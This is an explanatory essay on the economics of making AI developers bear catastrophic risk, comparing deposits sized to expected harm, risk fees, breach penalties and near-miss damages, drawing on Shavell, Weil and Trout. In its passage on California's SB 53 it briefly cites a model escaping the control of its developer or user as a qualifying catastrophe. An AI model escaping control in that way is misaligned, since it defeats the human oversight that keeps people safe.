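# Sizing a safety bond to the expected harm of an AI catastrophe instead of the full loss

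## What is an expected-harm stake, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An expected-harm stake is money that a company puts at risk as assurance against a catastrophe, equal to the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the dollar value of the harm. It is one of several proposals for making the developers of powerful AI bear the financial risk of what they build. The worst accidents could cost more than any company owns, so no company could put up the full amount. But if such an accident is very unlikely, the expected harm may be small enough for a large company to put up.

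### Deposits, triggers and expected values

A *stake* (S) is any sum that a party puts at risk as assurance of its conduct. The most familiar kind is the deposit that a tenant gives a landlord. The tenant pays a month's rent at the start and gets it back at the end, but the landlord keeps some or all of it if the tenant damages the home. A *deposit* is a stake that goes back to its owner unless a stated event, the *trigger*, occurs. People also call this a bond, and a safety bond is a bond in this sense, not the debt that governments and companies sell to investors.

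In rough outline, an AI developer would transfer the money to a neutral holder, such as a bank or government agency, under terms that fix the amount, the period covered and the trigger. If the trigger doesn't occur during that period, the holder would return the money, and the developer would lose only what it could have earned by using it elsewhere. If the trigger does occur, someone with authority, probably a court or regulator, would have to confirm this. The developer would then forfeit the deposit, and the holder would pay it to the victims or the public treasury.

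The trigger could be the catastrophe itself, a near miss, or proof that the developer broke a safety rule, so two probabilities matter. The *probability of catastrophe* (p) is the chance that the catastrophe happens during the period the stake covers. The *trigger probability* (t) is the chance that the trigger occurs in that period and that somebody acts on it. If the trigger is the catastrophe and enforcement never fails, t equals p. But t could be lower than p, because a court may be unable to trace a disaster to its source, and after the very worst disasters there may be no court. If the trigger is a breach of a safety rule, t could be much higher than p, because breaches could be far more common than the disaster the rule guards against.

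A raffle ticket that pays $600 with a chance of 1 in 6, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of $100, which is the chance times the prize. That is also the average payout per ticket for someone who buys a great many of them, though no single ticket pays $100. Expected harm is the same calculation with a loss in place of the prize. If p is the chance of the catastrophe and L is the *full loss*, meaning the dollar value of all the harm the catastrophe would cause, then the *expected harm* is pL.

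Suppose a thousand developers each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. On average, the group would cause one catastrophe and $1 trillion of harm, so each developer's share of the risk would be $1 billion. But each individual developer would actually cause either no harm or $1 trillion of it.

### The judgment-proof problem

Under liability law, a court can order a company to pay for the harm it does to people, and a company that foresees such an order has a reason to be careful. There would be little need for a separate stake if this always worked, but it stops working when the harm exceeds what the company owns.

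A party is *judgment-proof* when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so liability deters it too little. The legal economist Shavell (1986) gave the standard account in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and will therefore treat the larger liability exactly like a liability of $30,000. The term also applies to parties with large assets, such as Shavell's example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

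An AI developer with $10 billion could cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion in harm. It would go bankrupt and lose its $10 billion, the same amount it would lose if the harm were $50 billion or $50 trillion. Other people would bear the harm above $10 billion, so the company leaves it out of its calculation.

This distorts two decisions. The first is how much care to take. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million and would cut the probability of the catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The measure is worthwhile for society because it reduces expected harm by a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. But it reduces the company's expected loss by only a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million, so a company that considers only its own money will not pay for it.

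The company's other decision is whether to go ahead at all. If the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, a project that earns the company $300 million imposes $1 billion of expected harm and should not happen. But the company's own expected penalty is only $10 million, so the project looks very profitable to it.

Shavell's model puts the first distortion in general form. Let x be the amount spent on care, and let p(x) be the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, though by less and less for each extra dollar. The efficient level of care minimises the total of care and expected harm:

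x + p(x)L

At the minimum, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar, so it reduces the probability by 1/L. A company with assets y smaller than L instead minimises x + p(x)y, assuming it cares only about the average outcome and must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. It stops spending when another dollar reduces the probability by 1/y. In the example, society would want the developer to keep spending until an extra dollar cut the probability by only one in a trillion, but the developer stops when an extra dollar cuts it by one in ten billion. Care rises with the company's assets, and in Shavell's model a company with few enough assets takes no care at all.

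Shavell finds the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less than due care, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability entirely. That helps only if a court can say what due care is, which is likely to be harder for a new kind of AI system than for the fire exits of a nightclub. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews another qualification, from the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a nearly insolvent company has an accident, its victims take whatever money it has left, including money it could have spent on safety. Safety is therefore in effect cheaper for such a company, and it might even overspend. This effect is small for catastrophes with a very low probability, because victims would seldom have claimed the money.

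Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, adds that for firms with considerable assets, the judgment-proof problem matters only in large catastrophes. A big developer can pay for ordinary accidents, so ordinary liability gives it a reason to avoid them. As evidence that the problem is real, Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling, and reports that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes in that field. The evidence for AI developers is still theoretical, since none has faced a bill for a large catastrophe.

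The market will not fill the gap on its own either. If the person with $30,000 buys insurance for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else. A party that is not averse to risk will not buy insurance on those terms. The developer with $10 billion is in the same position, except that 99% of its premium would go to protecting other people.

### Two sizes for a stake

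An obvious remedy is to require anyone who carries on a dangerous activity to have enough money to pay for the worst result. For a deposit, this means setting the stake S equal to the full loss L. The developer could then no longer ignore any of the harm. But in the example it would have to post $1 trillion, a hundred times what it owns, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

Shavell objects that asset requirements can exclude parties with few assets whose activity is worthwhile. Suppose a chemical plant could cause losses of up to several million dollars, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. The plant is worth running if its owner would pay about $100,000 for the right to run it. A rule that demands $2 million in assets would exclude some owners who would pay that amount and might also take tolerable care. Shavell (2005) returns to this objection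 in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, while acknowledging that such requirements may improve decisions about risk.

This is the classic reason for looking at expected loss instead of full loss, and it leads to the second candidate, S = pL. With a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a full loss of $1 trillion, the two sizes compare as follows:

- the full loss, L, is $1 trillion;
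- the expected harm, pL, is $1 billion.

The developer with $10 billion has far too little to post the full loss, but it could post the expected harm with a tenth of its assets. The expected harm is the full loss multiplied by p, the probability of the catastrophe, so the stake is a smaller fraction of the loss when the catastrophe is less likely. The smaller stake is close to worthless as compensation, because it would pay victims a tenth of a cent for each dollar of harm. Any case for it therefore has to rest on how it affects the developer's behaviour before a catastrophe.

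In Shavell's chemical plant example, the test is whether the owner would pay $100,000, which would be gone whether or not the plant ever exploded. The owner would lose a $100,000 deposit only if the plant exploded, and Shavell does not claim that putting the money at risk in this way would make the owner careful enough.

### Three reference losses

The size of the stake under either rule depends on which catastrophe it covers, and "AI catastrophe" includes losses of vastly different sizes. Three losses can serve as reference points.

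The smallest figure is $1 billion, from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes the control of its developer or user. This threshold determines which risks developers must assess and report, but the law attaches no deposit to it. A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also uses $1 billion in property damage, but totals it over twelve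 months.

The middle figure, $1 trillion, is a reasonable round number for a disaster on the scale of a national economy. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that no single AI firm could cover a sufficiently bad event. It cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, and points out that someone might use an AI system to deploy a more destructive virus.

The largest is about $82 quadrillion ($82,000 trillion), for the death of everyone now alive. Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes fines for dangerous AI development, calculates this figure by valuing 8.2 billion lives at $10 million each.

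The $10 million is a rounded version of what US agencies call the value of a statistical life, which they use to decide whether a rule that prevents some deaths is worth its cost. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains the idea with an example. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of one statistical life is $10 million. This is not a price on any particular person, nor what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

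The EPA's default value of a statistical life is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $12 million after inflation. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the agency will stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $13.7 million for the base year 2024. For the US health department, Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Multiplying that range by 8.2 billion people gives a total of about $54 quadrillion to $176 quadrillion.

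So $82 quadrillion is on the low side by official American standards, but it isn't a reliable measurement. The agencies derive their values from small changes in risk, up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and their method doesn't justify applying those values to the certain death of everyone. The values also reflect American incomes, and people with less money can pay less for safety, so a figure based on worldwide incomes would be lower. The $82 quadrillion also leaves out future generations, whose loss many people would consider most of the harm.

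| Full loss (L) | What it stands for | Expected harm (pL) if p is 1 in 1,000 | Expected harm (pL) if p is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Property-damage threshold in SB 53 | $1 million | $1,000 |
| $1 trillion | Disaster on the scale of a national economy | $1 billion | $1 million |
| $82 quadrillion | Death of everyone now alive | $82 trillion | $82 billion |

A developer with $10 billion could post the full loss in the first row and would hardly need a discount. In the second row, it could not post the full loss but could manage the expected-harm stake. In the last row, it could not post even the discounted stake, which is still eight times what it owns at odds of one in a million. Extinction Bounties reaches a similar conclusion about its own figures, calling them "far, far too large to impose on people, or even entire companies".

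Whether pL is a good size for a stake depends on three separate questions. The first is whether a developer that stands to lose pL would take as much care as it should, and whether the answer changes if it pays the money as a certain fee instead of risking it as a deposit. The second is how to estimate p for an event that has never happened, when the developer who knows most about it gains from a low estimate. The third is whether frontier developers have enough money to cover the stake. A stake could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a stake that every developer can easily afford may not change anyone's behaviour.

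## Does a deposit equal to expected harm deter a developer?

A deposit equal to expected harm gives a developer very little reason to prevent a catastrophe. The deposit is the full loss multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe. But the developer forfeits the deposit only if the catastrophe happens, so it expects to lose only the deposit multiplied by that probability again.

### A fixed deposit

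Society wants a developer to choose the yearly safety spending x that minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is now the probability of a catastrophe during the year. A developer that cares only about the average outcome, and whose only exposure is a deposit S fixed in advance, instead minimises:

x + p(x)S

The developer spends as much on safety as would be best for everyone only if the deposit S equals the full loss L. With a smaller deposit, it stops spending too early, because it values each reduction in risk at only S/L of its value to everyone.

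If a regulator fixes the deposit at pL, that fraction is p itself, and the expected forfeit is:

p × pL = p²L

If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cause a full loss of $1 trillion, the deposit is $1 billion and the developer's expected forfeit is $1 million. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk, to 1 in 2,000. It would reduce expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected forfeit by only $500,000. The developer would therefore pay at most $500,000 for the measure, a thousandth of its value to society.

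A deposit equal to the expected harm gives a developer a weaker incentive than ordinary liability already does. Shavell gives the example of a judgment-proof person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Reducing that chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1,000 to society but only $100 to this person. If the person could lose only a deposit equal to the expected harm of $10,000, the same reduction would be worth $10 to them.

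A developer with $10 billion can already lose all of it in court, so taking a $1 billion deposit out of that money doesn't increase what the developer can lose. The deposit can still help where liability would fail. Owners can pay out a company's cash as dividends, or pledge its assets to lenders who rank ahead of accident victims, but they can't do either with money that a neutral party already holds.

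### A deposit that moves with the risk

The regulator could instead recalculate the deposit every year, so that a developer that halved its risk would also halve its deposit. This adds a second incentive to reduce risk, because the developer can use the money it gets back. The *carrying cost* (r) is the yearly cost of keeping money in a deposit instead of using it, as a share of the deposit. If the developer could earn 8% a year elsewhere and the holder pays no interest, r is 8%, and a $1 billion deposit costs the developer $80 million a year even if nothing goes wrong.

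The developer's expected yearly cost is then the carrying cost plus the expected forfeit:

rpL + p²L

At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the developer's carrying cost is $80 million and the expected forfeit is $1 million. At 1 in 2,000, the deposit is $500 million, so the carrying cost is $40 million and the expected forfeit is $250,000. Halving the risk therefore saves the developer about $41 million, roughly 8% of the $500 million that the reduction is worth to society. Only $750,000 of the saving comes from the smaller expected forfeit. Almost all of the incentive comes from the cost of tying up capital, which the developer would bear even if nobody ever collected a forfeit.

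The table shows what halving the risk is worth to society and to the developer at three levels of risk, assuming a full loss of $1 trillion and a carrying cost of 8%.

| Yearly probability before halving | Deposit (pL) | Value to society | Saving with a fixed deposit | Saving with a recalculated deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | $475 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $500 million | $500,000 | $41 million |
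| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $500,000 | 50 cents | $40,000 |

With a fixed deposit, the incentive nearly disappears for very rare catastrophes, which are the ones that make a discounted deposit attractive. With a recalculated deposit, it levels off at about 8% of the social value. A small reduction in the probability p then saves the developer (r + 2p)L per unit of probability and saves society L, so when p is tiny the developer's share is about r. The incentive would be right only if r were close to 100%, meaning that tying the money up for a year cost as much as losing it.

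The strength of the incentive also depends on r, the yearly return a developer gives up on the deposit, which is unrelated to how dangerous its system is. If the holder invests the deposit and pays the developer 4% interest, r drops from 8% to 4% and the incentive halves. A start-up short of cash that values its money at 20% a year would respond far more strongly than a rich rival whose system is equally dangerous. Neither gains anything from making its system safer unless the regulator notices the improvement and lowers the deposit.

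The deposit does slightly better as a barrier to entry. A fixed deposit of $1 billion has the same carrying cost as a recalculated one, so at a risk of 1 in 1,000 the developer expects to pay $81 million a year under either rule. That would stop a project that earns $50 million a year, but not one that earns $300 million and imposes $1 billion of expected harm.

### What else a developer stands to lose

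An obvious reply is that no real developer has only a deposit at risk. A company that caused a catastrophe could also lose its business and its reputation, and its staff could die. Let V be the dollar value that the developer puts on all of this. With a fixed deposit it now minimises:

x + p(x)(S + V)

The developer has the right incentive when S + V = L, so a dollar of V deters exactly as much as a dollar of deposit. The reply succeeds if V is close to L but matters much less if V is a small part of L.

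For most catastrophes short of extinction, the business itself is the largest thing a developer stands to lose. Trout points out that the simple judgment-proof model includes only a company's current assets and ignores its future profits, which its owners also lose if it fails. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, including those future profits, and a $1 trillion catastrophe would wipe it out. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 would then save the owners $250 million, half of what it is worth to society. Counting the business makes the gap between the owners' incentive and society's much narrower, but the $1 billion deposit does almost nothing to narrow it. For a $1 billion accident, there may be no gap at all. But $500 billion is less than a thousandth of 1% of the $82 quadrillion figure for human extinction.

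Fear of losing the business can also make a company less careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of an accident or poor profits. If accidents are the main threat, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the main threat, safety spending makes failure more likely, and the firm takes less care than the simple judgment-proof model predicts. Trout thinks poor profits are the main threat for many AI start-ups, since falling behind competitors is a more immediate danger to them than a rare disaster.

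There is some evidence from water pollution that firms take less care when their survival is at risk. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt. As they approached bankruptcy, their rate of releasing pollutants above permitted limits rose by 50%. After they filed, compliance returned to its earlier level.

Even a catastrophe might not destroy the business. Governments can't credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse, and Trout thinks AI increasingly looks like one. A disaster could also provoke a regulatory backlash, but if the owners expect a rescue, V is smaller than the value of the company. Managers may discount the loss further because they stay for only a few years. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, a manager who stays for five years has about a 99.5% chance of leaving before a catastrophe happens.

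Whether reputation adds much to deterrence depends on who the victims are. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) examined how the share prices of British firms moved when regulators announced penalties. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but harm to third parties had no such effect.

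Studies of pollution, where the victims are usually third parties, support the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violators lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so reputational damage accounted for little of the loss. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty. An engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid would also mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer.

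If the nine-to-one ratio applied anyway, a developer that forfeited $1 billion would lose $10 billion in total, or 1% of a $1 trillion loss. The comparison is imperfect because all of these studies concern much smaller harms, and customers might well desert a company that had caused thousands of deaths. But that would be the same loss of the business, which V should include only once.

Part of the reputational damage would also fall on competitors. Trout gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which turned the public and regulators against the whole American nuclear industry. Nuclear companies began inspecting and pressuring one another only in response to the accident. Without such a system, a developer pays the full cost of its own precautions but bears only some of the reputational damage from skipping them.

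The lives of the staff matter mainly in the worst case, since most of them would probably survive a $1 trillion disaster. In an extinction they would all die, and no bailout or bankruptcy could protect them. But 5,000 employees are only about one in 1.6 million people now alive. If each of them valued ten other lives as highly as their own, the group would still consider only about one death in 150,000.

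This arithmetic understates the motive when the perceived risk is high, because few people would accept a 10% chance of death for any ordinary salary. Yet some people who believe the odds are that bad build frontier AI anyway. Trout collects statements by leaders of AI companies, including a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation is 10% to 25%.

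One explanation is that each leader expects a competitor to build the same thing. Stopping would then do little for the leader's own safety, and a leader who trusts their own company more than its rivals might even feel safer racing. Another explanation is overconfidence. The company that moves fastest is likely to be one that underestimates the danger, and people protect themselves only from risks they believe in. The motive of self-preservation is therefore strongest when a developer thinks that the danger is large and that its own restraint would reduce it.

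Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. Trout concludes that competition and overconfidence matter more than judgment-proofness. This guess rests on intuition about two people, not on data. But if it is right, a $1 billion deposit would presumably change their behavior even less, which counts against the deposit too.

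### What a partial stake can achieve

A stake smaller than the full loss can still be useful if it keeps the wrong parties out. Shavell models a *minimum asset requirement*, which bars people from a dangerous activity unless they own at least a certain amount. In the model, the state can see people's assets, but not how careful they are or how much they gain from the activity. The rule doesn't make people who qualify any more careful, because they already stood to lose whatever they owned. It helps by excluding the people with the fewest assets, who would take the least care and ignore the most harm. As in the chemical plant example, it also excludes some people who should take part.

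In this model the best requirement is always below the full harm. Lowering the requirement slightly from the full harm lets in people who can pay for nearly all the harm they might cause, so they behave almost as they should. The few who should have stayed out do very little net damage, and the rest produce a real gain.

The best requirement can still be several times the expected harm. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 100 of harm, however careful people are, so expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity, and the rest would gain 15. Only those who gain 15 should take part.

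The best asset requirement is 50, which is half the full harm and five times the expected harm. Someone with assets of 50 expects to lose 5, just enough to cancel the smaller gain. If the requirement were 10, people with assets between 10 and 50 would take part whichever gain they stood to make. As a group they would do more harm than good, because their average gain is only 8.3 and the expected harm from each is 10.

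The example treats people's assets as fixed, but Shavell notes that companies can raise money, and that the best requirement is higher when they can do so cheaply. If raising money cost nothing, the best requirement would equal the full harm, because everyone would comply and then behave properly. This is a reason to set the stake well above pL for AI developers with ready access to investors, although none could raise $1 trillion at no cost.

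The results also depend on whether care makes accidents less likely, as in Shavell's model, or smaller. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, consider care that makes accidents smaller, and find that the best policy may be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. A fixed deposit gives a developer no reason to pay for containing a disaster, because the developer forfeits the same $1 billion whether the harm is $10 billion or $1 trillion.

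The best real-world evidence on partial stakes comes from Texas, which in 2001 began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond what they could pay themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that environmental outcomes improved substantially among small firms and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), a summary of the research, reports that small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably and that those with the worst records left the market, while large drillers hardly changed.

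Shavell's model predicts this kind of screening, but the drillers had to buy insurance and not just post a deposit. Insurers based each premium partly on the driller's safety record, and a driller had to pay it whether or not anything leaked.

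## For which kinds of payment is expected harm the right amount?

Expected harm is the right amount for a payment that a developer makes for certain. If the developer pays only when a trigger occurs, the payment has to be larger to make up for the times when it doesn't.

### The general rule

A developer has the right incentive to go ahead or hold back when the amount it expects to pay equals the harm it can expect to cause. With a stake S and a trigger probability t, it expects to pay tS. Setting this equal to the expected harm pL gives the rule:

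S = pL/t

The table applies the rule to a $1 trillion catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is $1 billion.

| When the developer pays | Trigger probability (t) | Right stake (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | $1 billion |
| After an event with a 1 in 4 chance | 25% | $4 billion |
| After an event with a 1 in 20 chance | 5% | $20 billion |
| After the catastrophe, if enforcement never fails | 0.1% | $1 trillion |
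| After the catastrophe, if enforcement fails half the time | 0.05% | $2 trillion |

The top row shows a *risk fee*, a payment equal to expected harm that the developer always makes and never gets back. When the trigger is the catastrophe itself and enforcement never fails, t equals p, so they cancel and the right stake is the full loss. A $1 billion deposit with that trigger is a thousand times too small, so the developer expects to forfeit only p²L.

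Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, compare two ways to punish a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. If the state punishes the company for using the tank, the penalty should equal the expected harm. If the state punishes it only when the tank bursts, the penalty should equal the actual harm. The penalty for using the tank is smaller, so a company with limited assets is more likely to be able to pay it.

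Limited assets also mean that a trigger can be too rare to be useful. A developer with assets A can't pay more than A, so its expected payment can reach pL only if t is at least pL/A. For a developer with $10 billion in assets and an expected harm of $1 billion, t must be at least 10%. If the trigger is any rarer, the right stake is more than the developer owns, so the developer is judgment-proof again.

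The developer has an incentive to take the right amount of care only if the probability of the trigger also falls in proportion to that of the catastrophe. Suppose a regulator puts a $20 billion stake on a trigger with a 5% chance of occurring and never adjusts the stake. A safety measure that halves the probability of the catastrophe is worth $500 million to society. If it also halves the chance of the trigger, the developer's expected payment falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer gains as much as society does. If the chance of the trigger stays at 5%, the developer gains nothing. But a measure that halves only the chance of the trigger, and not that of the catastrophe, would still save the developer $500 million.

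In general, the developer saves pL times the percentage fall in t, while society saves pL times the percentage fall in p. The incentive is right only if the percentages match. A regulator or court could correct this by re-estimating p and t for each developer and resetting the stake to pL/t, which would keep the expected payment at pL. A risk fee depends entirely on this updating, because the fee is always charged and the developer can't make payment less likely.

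### The risk fee

A risk fee is a corrective tax, like a carbon tax, that charges people for the harm they impose on others. A developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pay $1 billion a year, so a project that earned $300 million a year would no longer be worth pursuing. Halving the risk would save the developer $500 million a year, compared with about $41 million under a deposit of the same size that was recalculated for the lower risk.

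*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) points out that a company can often pay a tax or fee equal to the expected harm even when it could never pay for the actual harm. The fee also keeps rising with the size of the possible disaster, even when the harm would exceed the developer's assets. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. If the developer must pay for any harm it causes, it loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. The fee would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other.

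The main weakness of a fee is that it rewards only the precautions the assessor can observe. Shavell models this with oil tankers. The owners can train their crews, hire pilot boats or install sonar, but the state taxes them only on how much oil they carry, so they take no precautions. The tax does lead them to transport the right amount of oil, given how dangerous their ships are, but the ships are more dangerous than they should be. Similarly, a fee on the computing power that goes into an AI model would discourage large models without giving anyone a reason to make them safer.

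The same problem arises if some developers are more dangerous than others and the assessor can't tell which. In Shavell's model, the state's best option is then to charge every developer the average expected harm. Suppose one developer imposes $500 million of expected harm and another imposes $1.5 billion, so both pay $1 billion. The safer developer would abandon a project worth $700 million, even though that is more than the harm it is expected to cause. The more dangerous one would pursue a project worth $1.2 billion, even though its expected harm is $1.5 billion.

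Liability doesn't require the state to know the probability of an accident, because a court can measure the harm after it happens. Shavell therefore finds that liability works better than a tax as long as victims are likely enough to sue. He conjectures that taxes suit widespread air and water pollution, where it is hard to prove who caused the harm, and that liability suits oil spills and crane accidents.

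Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that AI is more like the oil spills than carbon emissions. Regulators would struggle to measure how much risk each AI developer adds, but victims could often trace their injuries to a specific system. The reverse is true of a company's carbon emissions, which regulators can measure but nobody can link to a particular flood. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, he adds that a tax on the size of AI systems would treat careful and careless developers alike.

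This is a good argument for liability when developers can pay for the accidents. It is much weaker for catastrophes that would leave a developer judgment-proof, a problem that Shavell leaves out of the model for simplicity.

A state can also combine the two. When victims don't always sue, Shavell finds that injurers should pay the full harm whenever someone does sue, and that a tax should cover only the expected harm not covered by lawsuits. The same reasoning applies when a developer doesn't have enough assets to pay for the full harm. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, a developer that would lose $10 billion in court already expects to lose $10 million, so its fee could be $990 million instead of $1 billion. Trout has proposed charging fees of this kind through a government indemnity programme.

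A fee is in a sense permission to endanger others, and many people would object to it for that reason. A developer that expects to earn $2 billion from a project with $1 billion of expected harm would pay the fee and go ahead, and on the economic view it should. But the people at risk never agreed to this, and paying $1 billion to the treasury doesn't make them any safer. The fee is also the same for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as for a certain loss of $1 billion. A society that would prefer the certain loss should charge more than the expected harm for the gamble. If the risk is extinction, it is hard to see how any use of the money could make up for it.

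The objection is weaker if the fee is added to safety rules instead of replacing them. The law could forbid the most dangerous conduct, punish any developer that engages in it, and charge the fee only for the risk that remains.

### Penalties for a proven breach

Suppose a rule requires developers to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and one developer skips the test. If this adds 1 in 10,000 to the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it adds $100 million of expected harm. That would be the right penalty if inspectors caught every breach. If they catch only a quarter of breaches, the penalty should be four times as large:

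$100 million / 0.25 = $400 million

This is the general rule again, with the added expected harm in place of pL and the chance of detection in place of t. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls it the multiplier principle and finds early versions in the work of Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. The principle owes much of its modern influence to the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968.

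The $400 million penalty is 1/2,500 of the full loss. The developer in the running example could easily pay it, and would owe it even if no catastrophe occurred. Polinsky and Shavell say the state should add the cost of imposing the penalty. If each prosecution costs $10 million, the penalty should be $410 million.

If inspections are expensive, the state could inspect less and fine more. A $4 billion fine with a 2.5% chance of detection has the same expected cost as a $400 million fine with a 25% chance. Becker concluded that fines should be as high as possible to save on enforcement. But a developer with $10 billion could not pay the right fine if the chance of detection were below 1%. Polinsky and Shavell add that very high fines are a poor choice when people are risk-averse.

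Courts also weaken deterrence when they clear the guilty or convict the innocent. Suppose inspectors investigate a quarter of all developers, and courts then wrongly clear 20% of those that broke the rule and wrongly convict 5% of those that followed it. A developer that follows the rule has a 1.25% chance of a penalty, and one that breaks it has a 20% chance. Breaking the rule raises the chance by only 18.75 percentage points, so the penalty would have to be about $533 million.

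The multiplier principle is harder to apply when inspectors catch serious breaches more often than minor ones. Suppose a less serious version of the breach above adds $50 million of expected harm, and inspectors catch it only 10% of the time. If the state multiplies the harm by four in both cases, the minor breach carries a $200 million penalty and an expected cost of $20 million. A developer that switches from the serious breach to the minor one saves $80 million, although the switch reduces expected harm by only $50 million. The developer then has too little reason to stop altogether, because stopping would save it only another $20 million while preventing the remaining $50 million of expected harm.

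Craswell shows that the principle works in such cases only if courts calculate the multiplier case by case. But here that would mean a $500 million penalty for the minor breach and a $400 million penalty for the serious one. It would be hard to persuade a judge or the public that the minor breach deserves the larger penalty.

All of these calculations treat a penalty as a price. Under them, a developer that would gain more than $100 million from skipping the test should skip it and accept the expected penalty. If a society wants the rule obeyed even then, the expected penalty only has to exceed what the developer would gain by breaking it. Craswell notes that if people can avoid all liability by meeting a clear standard, and courts make no errors, the state can set the penalty as high as it likes without discouraging any lawful activity.

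Fines on individuals could then be far smaller than the multiplier principle implies. Extinction Bounties argues that a fine of $1 million for developing frontier AI would deter talented researchers, because they have many other ways to earn a good living. Bounty hunters could collect the fine again, perhaps every day, if the work continued, so nobody could pay once and carry on. Such fines could work as a ban, but they don't help decide how much is worth spending on safety if development is legal.

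The bounty hunters come from a broader proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* suggests paying private parties to find and prove offences, punishing almost all crimes with fines, and requiring everyone to have insurance that can cover the fines. A later post, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, sets each fine at the social harm of the offence divided by the chance of catching it, plus enforcement costs. Good bounty hunters would raise that chance, lowering the right fine to an amount more companies could afford.

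The later post also describes a serious weakness. Suppose the fine is $400 million and the bounty is $50 million. A hunter with proof of a breach could offer to keep quiet for $200 million, and both the hunter and the developer's insurer would be better off. Such deals would reduce the chance of a penalty without making anyone safer. Hanson would ban most contact between hunters and insurers, but then a hunter who saw a breach coming could not warn the insurer in time to prevent it.

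Even perfect enforcement would leave some of the risk. A regulator can punish a breach only if somebody foresaw the danger well enough to write a rule about it. Weil argues that no set of rules short of a ban on sufficiently capable models could currently ensure that frontier AI is safe. A developer that follows every rule also pays nothing for the danger that remains. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about safety regulation in general, which tends to allow too much of the dangerous activity.

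### Near-miss damages

Weil's own proposal would charge developers for catastrophic risk when one of their systems causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Courts would award these *near-miss damages* as a form of punitive damages, on top of compensation for the injuries.

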